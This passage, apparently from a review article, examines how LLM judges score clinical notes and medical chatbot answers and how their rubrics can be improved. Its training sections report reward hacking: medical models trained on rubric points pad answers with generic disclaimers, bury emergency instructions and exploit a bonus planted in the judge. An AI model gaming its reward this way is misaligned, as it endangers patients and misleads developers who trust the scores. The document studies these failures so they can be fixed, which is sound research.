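The list of facts alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement in D. In a smaller test, giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised D from 0.570 to 0.634, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Separate verdicts can miss invented content, because a note can include every fact on the list and also an invented prescription, which explains the low 0.66 on added or altered statements.

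Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the notes with a missing fact, and it caught only four of the 57 where the fact still appeared elsewhere. On notes from real commercial scribes, it flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which reviewers had confirmed no fault. Fox and colleagues set both methods' flagging rules after seeing some results, and they build evaluation tools commercially, so an independent replication would be useful.

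The contrast between missing and added content is better supported. It held for two of the variants when a Gemini model replaced the GPT model, with D of 0.55 and 0.68 on missing facts and about 0.95 on the rest. It may not hold for people. In a study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors.

### Incomplete answers and different reasons

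Judges also have trouble detecting omissions in chatbot answers, which have no transcript to check against. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, using increasingly detailed rubrics. One dataset had 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, for which clinicians had listed every omission and its severity. The other had 1,281 answers from HealthBench, whose labels are weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 produced them by checking the answers against physicians' criteria.

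The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each judge separated complete answers from incomplete ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They excluded one combination in which the judge used the same criteria as the labels. The rest scored 0.49 to 0.56 on the first dataset and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

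When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge listed all or nearly all of the omissions the clinician named in 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2% and none in 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make lifting unsafe. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, made these comparisons.

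Two of the error types that DeLucia and colleagues defined directly involve recommendations. In one, the judge gives credit for a general "consult your doctor" when the clinician expected specific guidance, such as which symptoms to watch for. It is unclear how often this happens, because the paper defines the error this way but uses the same code in its results section for a different problem, poorly chosen checklist items.

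The judge also marks answers down for lacking emergency warnings when nothing about the question is urgent. Such a judge would presumably score an answer higher if it included the unneeded warning, which is close to a preference for recommendations. But DeLucia and colleagues inferred the error from the judge's explanations and did not test whether adding the warning raised the score. The most common false alarm was broader, with the judge objecting to the absence of something the clinician considered inessential. This happened in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric.

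One of the rubrics may encourage such objections. It gives 4 out of 5 to an answer with everything the patient needs to act safely, and 5 to one that also anticipates pitfalls and follow-up needs. A judge that followed the rubric would prefer the answer with more advice when both were safe.

### Crediting advice because it is there

Fox and colleagues attribute missed omissions to the judge having no text to examine when a fact is absent. A similar explanation might also apply to unneeded advice. In the sore-throat example, a judge that checks only what is on the page would credit the correct diet advice without looking for a reason to include it.

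If this explanation is right, judges should be worse at spotting advice that is merely unneeded than advice that the record contradicts, such as the antibiotic. That would fit with judges giving credit for vague referrals and requiring emergency warnings. It would also fit with the high scores the German judges gave for brevity, since a judge that doesn't check whether a sentence is needed has little reason to call a text wordy.

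The strongest evidence against this explanation is that judges detected added statements well when they had a transcript. To recognise an added statement as unsupported, a judge has to look for it in the transcript and fail to find it. Judges can therefore notice an absence when they have a specific sentence to check. Unneeded advice also gives them a sentence to check, so by this reasoning it should be easier to catch than an omission.

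Added statements usually lowered the score even though they gave the judge more to read, which is also evidence against a general preference for extra content. The best variant on added and altered statements had a D of 0.944 over 202 pairs. Even if all its failures had involved the 95 additions, its D on those would still have been about 0.88.

However, the judge in that experiment only had to decide whether the transcript supported the note. If a doctor prescribes an unneeded antibiotic for a viral sore throat and the scribe records it accurately, the judge should pass the note. That verdict doesn't show whether the judge could identify the prescription as unneeded. Judging a chatbot's answer requires that ability, because the judge has to work out what a doctor should have advised.

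Judges can do some of that work from medical knowledge. Fox and colleagues tested one of their judge variants, without source documents, on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection in which physicians labelled clinical errors. Its D was 0.83, and it caught 51.3% of the faulty texts while flagging 10% of the sound ones. But every MEDEC error replaces a correct statement with a wrong one, so the two versions contain about the same amount of advice, and the test doesn't show whether the judge can spot a statement that is correct but unneeded.

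The explanation is therefore too simple if it means that judges can't question what they see. A narrower version may still hold, that judges can check whether advice is needed but tend not to unless the prompt makes them. A researcher could test this by having the same judge grade the same answers twice, once for overall quality and once after the judge has named the finding in the record that justifies each recommendation. If the judge marked down the diet paragraph only in the second grading, that would show it could check the advice but didn't until prompted.

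Fox and colleagues have released their pairs of notes, and a first test using these would take less work. Their lists of facts include treatment plans and instructions on when to seek help, so some of the removed and added statements are probably recommendations. If judges favour recommendations, they should detect a removed recommendation more often than a removed piece of medical history, and penalise an added recommendation less often than other additions.

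## Training a clinical model on rubric points: advice added to recover a score

Developers also use judges' scores to train the models that write clinical text. If a judge gives credit for advice just because it is there, the trained model can learn to add it. This can happen even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, because the problem may be how the points are added up.

### How summed points work

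HealthBench has a separate list of physicians' criteria for each conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and harmful suggestions. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

score = Σ pᵢmᵢ / Σ max(pᵢ, 0),

where pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator counts only positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1.

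In a constructed case, a 58-year-old man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes and that it is spreading to his left arm. The rubric has five criteria:

- Tells him to call emergency services now (10 points)
- Tells him to stop what he is doing and sit down (4 points)
- Suggests having a list of his medicines ready (3 points)
- Suggests noting when the pain began (3 points)
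- Recommends a later check of his blood pressure and cholesterol (2 points)

The table shows how three possible answers score under the ordinary sum and two alternatives. One alternative deducts 10 points for leaving out the emergency call, and the other gives no points to an answer that leaves it out.

| Answer | Summed points | With a 10-point penalty | With the call required |
|---|---|---|---|
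| Emergency call only | 10/22 (45%) | 10/22 (45%) | 10/22 (45%) |
| Four lesser pieces of advice only | 12/22 (55%) | 2/22 (9%) | 0 |
| All five | 22/22 (100%) | 22/22 (100%) | 22/22 (100%) |

Under the ordinary sum, the answer that could kill the man scores higher than the one that could save him. A penalty corrects this only if it is larger than 2 points, and every extra piece of minor advice in the rubric raises that minimum. Penalties may also have no effect at the bottom of the scale. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any negative score to zero, so another harmful suggestion doesn't lower the score of an answer already at zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) avoids this by letting a single conversation score below zero.

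*ConRub-Med* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, and penalties for incorrect content seem to have helped. Models that could only gain points scored higher in training (0.780 to 0.802) than models that also lost points for incorrect content (about 0.75). But with otherwise matched settings, the model trained without penalties did worse on medical tests, averaging 49.3 against 51.5.

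A required criterion is stricter because no amount of other advice can make up for missing it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly includes a flag for safety-critical errors, which good marks elsewhere cannot cancel.

Neither change affects the third answer, which scores 100% even if the emergency call comes in its tenth paragraph. To prevent that, the rubric would have to require the call to come first.

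### A consultation model that scored higher and answered worse

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions, with summed rubric points as the reward. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a ByteDance model, Doubao-mini, judged them against rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. It ran for 300 steps, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

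They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, similar to what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both. It agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but it was noticeably worse on the group of criteria about complex responses.

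Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the 4B model and tested it during training, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps.

How bad this looked depended greatly on the evaluator. When scored by Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points and appropriateness fell by only 8.2. A developer who relied on those scores might have considered the training a success. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%.

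In one example, the trained model's answer first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters. In another, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", and the model replied with 10,890 characters that met neither of the physicians' two criteria. One was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. Liu and colleagues don't report how often urgent instructions came late.

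Their explanation is that every point counts equally in training, but some are much easier to earn. Suppose a model tells 60% of patients with symptoms like the man's to call emergency services. Raising that to 70% would gain an average of 1 point on the chest-pain rubric, but the model would have to recognise more heart attacks. Suggesting a list of medicines in 90% of answers instead of 20% would gain an average of 2.1 points, and the model would only have to learn to add the list routinely.

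### What the training score paid for

Liu and colleagues also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the training score changed. This resembles the matched-text test described earlier, but without clinicians' scores or filler of equal length. The table shows the changes on a 100-point scale, both for summed rubric points and for the protocol-level rubrics the researchers propose as a fix.

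| Edit | Summed points | Protocol-level rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Adding the unwarranted test raised the summed score less than a simple rewording did, so the score didn't reward inappropriate advice as such. It also didn't penalise that advice, because no criterion forbade it. Under the definition used here, that is a missing penalty, not a recommendation preference. Adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the score far more, by 22.7 points. A model trained on this score would therefore probably add a lot of sound but unneeded advice, like the diet paragraph in the sore-throat example, and the score wouldn't discourage it from recommending an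 occasional needless test.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The results below are all for the 4B model. Each is an average over three seeds, except the untrained model's.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Summed points, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
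| Summed points, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| The same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Cutting the length by 42% barely helped, which is another reason to doubt that length-adjusted scores alone would solve the problem. Giving critical criteria more weight didn't help either. This is surprising, because on the chest-pain rubric the extra weight would put the answer with only the emergency call ahead by 30/42 to 12/42. The weighting may have failed because a model can earn the critical points and still collect all the others, so adding advice still raises its score.

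### Grouping criteria by stage of care

A protocol-level rubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. An LLM does the sorting once, before training. Each group carries the combined points of its criteria, and an answer earns them only if it meets every criterion in the group:

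score = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ,

where Wₖ is the number of points for group k, and sₖ is 1 if all its criteria hold and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that forfeits the group's points whatever else the answer contains. In practice, the LLM rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on the whole paragraph.

Under grouped scoring, adding a piece of advice earns the model nothing if the answer still fails another criterion in the group, but earns the whole group's points if that advice was all that was missing.

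On the chest-pain rubric, the emergency call and the three things to do while waiting might form one group worth 20 points, and the later check-up a second group worth 2. The answer with only the lesser advice would fall from 12/22 to 2/22. But under a strict reading of the formula, the answer with only the emergency call would fall to 0, because it doesn't mention sitting down or the list of medicines. A clinician therefore needs to review the grouping. Liu and colleagues' automatic checks confirm that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the groups make medical sense.

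Points still add up across groups. One of the paper's examples concerns a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

- Recognising the emergency (59 points)
- Explaining possible causes (118 points)
- Describing the expected tests (36 points)
- Communicating clearly (20 points)

An answer that failed to send this patient for urgent care could still earn up to 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. It might also lose the communication points, which require a closing summary of the key safety message, but it could still score up to 66%.

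Compared with summing points, protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness by 10.8 points for the 4B model and 16.3 for the 8B model, without reducing coverage. In the baby fever example, the answer was about half as long and met both criteria. However, both models remained well below their untrained versions. Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well for the 4B model and slightly better for the 8B model (47.6 against 45.8), so the grouping may not be needed in medicine.

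The researchers got better results still with a simpler method: they trained the same 4B model to imitate a published set of high-scoring answers, with no reinforcement learning. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage roughly equalled that of the model trained with protocol-level rubrics. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the protocol-level model lost almost nothing. A developer who only wanted better consultation answers would have good reason to try imitation first.

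### When the rubric omits the fault

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal a few months earlier but explained it differently. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results.

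A stronger judge solved part of the problem. During training with the weak judge, the share of newly earned points that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

However, even the model trained with the strong judge seemed to get worse overall. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, it also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

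| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The panel's instructions for this comparison were to pay special attention to factual errors and mark down padding, which probably increased the gap. The ratings also come from LLMs, and no physician compared the two sets of answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall decline was much smaller, at 0.24 points.

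Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the points came from criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% from criteria that check for errors or forbid something. After training, the model earned more of the points for containing something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the points for avoiding errors or forbidden content.

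The largest rise was in points for safety disclaimers, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything. The model earned 25.6% of these points before training and 60.4% after. This rise is the most direct evidence in these studies that training on rubric points increases recommendations. Such disclaimers are easy to write because the same sentence fits almost any question. Some were probably useful, but the study doesn't report how many suited the patient.

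Liu and colleagues argue that the summing is at fault, because changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But another of their experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding one criterion to the summed rubric, for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping the original criteria had raised it to 34.9, so adding the missing criterion helped about as much as changing the sum. Protocol-level rubrics with the extra criterion reached 43.1.

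Liu and colleagues also tested how the training judge applied that extra criterion. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and 80.5% after the researchers inserted a mildly inappropriate recommendation. But it failed slightly more, 81.7%, when they only added terms from the rubric. It may have been penalising added material in general, rather than inappropriate advice specifically.

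### Planting a preference in the judge

Neither study can show what would happen if the judge itself favoured something irrelevant, because nobody knows exactly which preferences their judges had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a known preference. One judge scored answers normally, while a second added half a point whenever it found a chosen feature:

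training score = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The features that earned a bonus were certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately with a bonus for each feature, using HealthBench questions in one set of runs. The model learned to exploit the bonus for words, blessings and self-praise, but not the one for format. Training without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

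The model exploited some features much sooner than others. Blessings increased sharply at about step 68, the chosen words at about step 91, and self-praise only at about step 460. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, while the other two features were about equally common in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a shortcut faster when that shortcut tends to appear in answers that already score well.

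If so, a preference for recommendations could be especially easy to exploit, since good medical answers often contain advice. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but their method would suit such a test. A researcher could add the bonus whenever an answer contains any recommendation, then have clinicians check whether the trained model's advice became less appropriate.

None of the three studies measured harm to patients. They tested models much smaller than the leading ones on written questions, mostly with other LLMs as evaluators, so it is unknown how much a buried instruction would harm a patient.

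### Choosing a prompt by its score

A team can get a similar effect by choosing between prompts, without training a model. Suppose it tests two chatbot prompts on cases like the man with chest pain. With the first, every answer contains only the instruction to call emergency services and scores 10/22, or 45%. With the second, every answer includes the four lesser pieces of advice but only half include the emergency call, so the average is 17/22, or 77%. If the team keeps the higher-scoring prompt, half of these patients won't get the one instruction they need.

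Choosing a prompt by its score leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it still selects the behaviour that the score favours. The more prompts a team tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a weakness in the judge or rubric. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a perspective led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, points out that software can now run this search automatically, and cites a study in which the gains matched those of retraining. Prompts have the advantage that people can read them. A clinician might notice an instruction to "always include follow-up advice", whereas the same habit in a trained model would show only in its answers.

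The Johns Hopkins group argues that a judge becomes part of the treatment being tested once its scores decide which version patients get. The judge therefore shouldn't supply the only evidence that the new version is better. They ask for a separate clinical test:

- The new version competes directly with the one it would replace, on cases that nobody used during development.
- The assessors had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version, and they don't know which system wrote each answer or how the judge scored it.
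- The team decides in advance what result would be good enough, and examines harms and failures in particular groups of patients separately.

The cases stop being a fair test once a team uses the results to make further changes. The group would accept a comparison of this kind, followed by a monitored release, for a minor change that is easy to reverse. A high-risk change that is hard to reverse would also need a trial in the clinic where staff will use it. Rules set before the trial would require the change to be withdrawn if clinical performance fell short, even if the judge's scores improved.

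The group says that the feasibility and benefits of these proposals still need testing. For the two chest-pain prompts, though, even a small version would probably be enough, because clinicians who read twenty unlabelled answers from each would quickly notice that about ten from the higher-scoring prompt never mention an ambulance.

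## Rewriting the rubric or the judge's instructions

A developer who suspects that a judge gives text a higher score just for containing advice can start by changing the rubric or the judge's instructions. This takes little effort, needs no access to the model's internals and is easy to undo. The table shows six kinds of change, each applied to the sore-throat case.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
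| Wording of a criterion | "Gives the advice this patient needs" replaces "provides recommendations" |
| Scored examples | The prompt includes the antibiotic answer with the clinician's score of 1 |
| Reference answer | The prompt includes a doctor's own reply to the patient |
| Separate yes-or-no items | "Does the answer list the signs that should bring the patient back?" |
| Penalty | The answer loses a point for advice the patient doesn't need |
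| Condition for credit | Advice earns nothing if the answer also recommends an unsuitable drug |

No published study appears to have tried any of these changes specifically to reduce a preference for recommendations. Most studies measured whether the judge's scores moved closer to clinicians' scores in general. The closest to direct evidence is the result from the protocol-level rubrics, where regrouping the criteria changed the effect of an unwarranted test on the score from a 0.3-point gain to a 5.8-point loss.

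### Three rubrics for a sore throat

Suppose a rubric gives credit for explaining that the illness should clear by itself, and more credit for recommendations. Besides the plain, diet and antibiotic answers, a fourth helps to show how a repair can go wrong. The bare answer explains that the illness should clear by itself but leaves out the warning signs. The three versions of the rubric are:

- **Original:** 1 point for the explanation and 1 for each recommendation.
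- **Penalty only:** 1 point for the explanation, minus 1 for each recommendation the patient doesn't need.
- **Rewritten:** 1 point for the explanation and 2 for the signs that should bring the patient back, minus 1 if the answer contains unneeded but harmless advice. An answer that recommends an unneeded treatment with a risk of harm scores 0 overall.

| Answer | Original | Penalty only | Rewritten |
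|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Diet | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Antibiotic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original rubric ranks the plain answer below the diet and antibiotic answers. The penalty ties the plain answer for first with the bare answer, but puts the diet answer last because it deducts more for two pieces of harmless advice than for one harmful prescription. Only the rewritten rubric ranks the plain, diet and antibiotic answers in the same order as the clinician.

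These scores assume that the judge treats the prescription as unjustified because antibiotics don't work on viruses. A judge that treated it as justified would give the antibiotic answer 3 points under the rewritten rubric, the same as the plain answer. Rewording the rubric can't correct that medical error, but it does remove the extra point the original gave for the prescription.

The rewritten rubric takes more work, because someone has to decide what advice each patient needs. A rubric for back pain, for example, needs different warning signs from one for a sore throat.

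### How judges read the levels of a scale

Some published scales avoid rewarding extra detail. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, gives 5 out of 5 for completeness to an answer with all the essential information, even if it leaves out inessential details found in the reference answer. The plain answer could therefore score as high as the diet answer. By contrast, a rubric that DeLucia and colleagues tested reserved the top score for answers that also anticipated pitfalls and follow-up needs. The *HealMed* wording doesn't penalise the diet paragraph, though, so a developer would still need a separate criterion for irrelevant advice.

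Written definitions can also make judges more consistent. In their study of facts missing from visit notes, Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade how important each detail was. The kappa between two models was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one, although part of the rise may come from using a different pair of models and different details. Two clinicians later used the same rubric to grade errors in notes, and 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing ones exactly, with the rest one level away.

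That rubric defines a critical error as one that would plausibly change clinical action or safety. A similar definition might help a judge treat an unneeded antibiotic as worse than unneeded diet advice. But Fox and colleagues tested the rubric only on the content of notes, not on whether advice suited the patient.

Absolute words such as "all", "every" and "only" may cause a different problem if the judge reads them literally. A person grading "every recommendation is indicated" might ignore a harmless remark about drinking plenty of water, but the judge might fail the whole answer because of it.

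Evidence from 2026 suggests this could happen but doesn't establish it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared automated judges with human ratings, mostly of non-medical text. One set was essays by people learning English, with level 5 of the grammar scale labelled "native-like". Of the human scores for these essays, 36.3% were at level 4 or 5. The share was at most 4.2% for Jev and for each of the three main LLM judges.

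Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges may read the rubric literally. Their other possible explanations include rating conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric omitted, shared training data and a reluctance to give top marks. They can't tell these explanations apart because they didn't reword any of the rubric's levels. They suggest removing the "native-like" label and running the judges again.

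Another model, Perplexity's Decider, was given the same texts, and its scores exactly matched the essay ratings 51.0% of the time, almost as often as individual raters matched the average of their colleagues (51.4%). The wording therefore doesn't force every model to score low. The study tested general disagreement with people, not the preference for recommendations, but it gives developers a reason to try any strict new criterion on answers that clinicians consider sound.

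### Examples, guidelines and a cough medicine

Krolik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation*, changed the prompt more extensively. Their GPT-4o judge scored a system's answers to medical questions on six criteria: relevance, succinctness, medical accuracy, hallucination (invented content), completeness and coherence. The dataset had 94 assessment sets, each with a question, a correct answer and the system's answer. On a scale of 0 to 3, the judge's mean absolute error fell from 1.20 with the first prompt to 0.94 with scored examples and 0.62 with guidelines.

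Genovese and colleagues describe only one dataset, so it is unclear whether the cases used to refine the prompt were separate from those used to measure the error. If they were the same, 0.62 is probably too optimistic, because a prompt adjusted to fit 94 cases will usually fit them better than new ones. Genovese and colleagues also note that the comparison used a single reviewer, so the guidelines may have fitted the judge to one person's habits.

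One case shows why a lower error isn't always better. The question was whether the patient had been prescribed asthma treatment, and the system's answer included a cough medicine that doctors don't typically use for asthma. The medical team gave the answer full marks on all six criteria. The judge took off a point for succinctness, correctness, hallucination and completeness, and its objection to the cough medicine looks right.

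Mean absolute error counts those four lost points as the judge's mistakes, so the error for this case is 4/6, or 0.67, slightly worse than the final average of 0.62. The judge would have had to overlook the cough medicine to match the medical team perfectly.

Encouragingly, the judge didn't give full credit for a drug just because the answer named it. But the answer only reported the patient's record and recommended nothing. The study therefore tested general disagreement and doesn't show whether examples or guidelines reduce a preference for recommendations.

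Other results are mixed. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of patient-record summaries in which adding examples made GPT-4o a worse judge. In another study, of online psychotherapy sessions, detailed guidelines raised the average correlation between judges and people by about 24%. In the German audit, written rules made every judge's pointwise scores less accurate. A developer has to test each addition on the judge and the kind of text that the clinic will use, with cases that weren't used to write the prompt.

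### A doctor's answer or the patient's later record

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare the advice with. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, has GPT-4o compare each response with a physician's. A response scores 1 only if it matches the physician's explanation, next steps and urgency, includes any warnings the physician gave, and contains no factual errors. It scores at most 0.5 if it leaves out a key recommendation, and 0 if it dangerously understates the urgency or sends the patient to emergency care unnecessarily.

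This scale discourages both withholding advice and giving too much, which a penalty alone can't do. If the physician had told the sore-throat patient to rest and wait, the antibiotic answer couldn't score 1, because its next steps would differ. The diet answer could still score 1, because the scale doesn't rule out harmless extra advice. The scale also caps a correct answer at 0.5 if it is too generic to act on, which may encourage a model to add details.

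*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) based its reference answers on what later happened to the patient. For each decision during a hospital stay, an LLM that could see the rest of the stay wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric. The tested models saw only the earlier part of the record. A rubric could therefore reward a model for suggesting a dose change that the doctors made, but also for suggesting an unneeded test that they ordered.

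Four physicians reviewed the rubrics for 230 cases from 101 patients. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed the spine cases, and two family doctors reviewed cases involving obesity. They could reject, edit, add or reorder criteria. All their edits concerned clinical content, such as accuracy and completeness, rather than communication or following instructions.

However, the surgeons changed only 3.4% of the criteria they reviewed, and the family doctors changed none. Both groups more often found criteria irrelevant (about 17% for the surgeons and 6% for the family doctors).

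The physicians then used the rubrics they had reviewed to grade answers, and the LLM judge agreed with them with a kappa of 0.42. Nagar and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, but it is only moderate on the Landis–Koch scale they cite. Adding five examples to the judge's prompt made almost no difference. The kappa measures overall agreement after the physicians' review, so it doesn't show whether their edits improved the judge or affected any preference for recommendations.

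The physicians' comments are more relevant to a preference for recommendations, because the two pairs disagreed about how much advice a good answer should contain. The surgeons wanted the model to be exhaustive, and one comment from their group described missing something as "medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the main answer first and fewer tests, because resources are limited.

The same split appeared when the physicians compared answers without knowing which model had written them. The surgeons preferred Nagar and colleagues' trained model over GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, and the family doctors did in 48.0%. On the main test set, the trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000. The two groups also reviewed different kinds of cases, so length and thoroughness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a penalty for surplus advice would probably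 bring a judge's preferences closer to the family doctors' and further from the surgeons'.

### Changing the instruction and nothing else

A developer can also keep the criteria unchanged and tell the judge what to value. *CLEVER* prompted GPT-4o to assess conciseness from the viewpoint of "a practicing physician who must make reliable decisions efficiently", and its ratings diverged from those of the medical professionals.

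The paper reports no run without the conciseness instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the disagreement, increased it or had no effect. The medical professionals also agreed poorly with one another about factuality. For one pair of models, the intraclass correlation between single raters was at most 0.14, so no judge could have matched all of them closely.

*CLEVER* was written by employees of John Snow Labs, which trained two of the three models being compared. The paper acknowledges that the training of the company's models may have favoured brevity, in which case the instruction would have helped them. Its suggestion that GPT-4o favoured its own text is hard to reconcile with its statement that GPT-4o preferred the company's smaller model. The study measured general disagreement and didn't test whether asking for conciseness makes a judge less likely to reward unneeded advice.

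Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison that *CLEVER* lacks. In *One note in three*, they audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes. One model proposed possible errors, and judges confirmed or rejected them. For 1,295 of the proposed errors, the researchers gave the same judge the same evidence under two different instructions. The strict one told it to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one told it to confirm an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

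| Judge | Instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction moved the share of confirmed errors by 69.7 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by only 8.4. Under the lenient instruction, Claude confirmed 902 errors it had previously rejected and didn't reject any it had previously confirmed.

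The effect was very large for some matters of judgment. When the proposed error was text under the wrong heading, the panel confirmed 4.3% of cases under the strict instruction, while Claude confirmed 88.5% under the lenient one. Whether a patient needs a piece of advice is also a matter of judgment, so verdicts on unneeded advice could be just as sensitive to the instruction. Fox and colleagues didn't test this, because the audit looked for errors in recording the consultation, not for poor advice.

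The audit also does not establish which instruction was better. Two clinicians reviewed 13 errors that the panel had considered important but rejected, and they called all 13 genuine, which favours the lenient instruction. But they also upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept most of what they were shown.

A judge that rejects far more recommendations under new instructions may just be stricter about all of them, so the developer also needs to count the appropriate ones it rejects.

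### When a penalty rewards withholding advice

Wrongly rejected advice matters because models and developers respond to scores. Let c be the credit for a needed recommendation, p the penalty for an unneeded one, and f the share of needed recommendations that the judge mistakes for unneeded. On average, a needed recommendation earns

(1 − f)c − fp.

Leaving it out earns nothing. Giving the advice therefore raises the average score only if

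p/c < (1 − f)/f.

If the judge misjudges 20% of needed recommendations, the penalty has to be less than four times the credit, and if it misjudges 40%, less than 1.5 times. With a larger penalty, a model trained on the score would learn to withhold advice that patients need. For comparison, the strict judge in the study of evidence-sufficiency prompting called about 40% of safe answers unsafe.

Taking away all of an answer's points for recommending an unneeded and harmful treatment is riskier still. Suppose a model adds suitable advice about paracetamol to the plain sore-throat answer. The rewritten rubric gives no credit for pain relief, so the answer still scores 3. If the judge mistakes paracetamol for an unneeded and harmful treatment 10% of the time, the average falls to 2.7, and the model scores higher by leaving out the pain relief.

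Awarding a point for suitable pain relief would fix this. The answer would then score 4 when the judge got it right and 3.6 on average. The advice would be worth including as long as the judge made this mistake less than 25% of the time.

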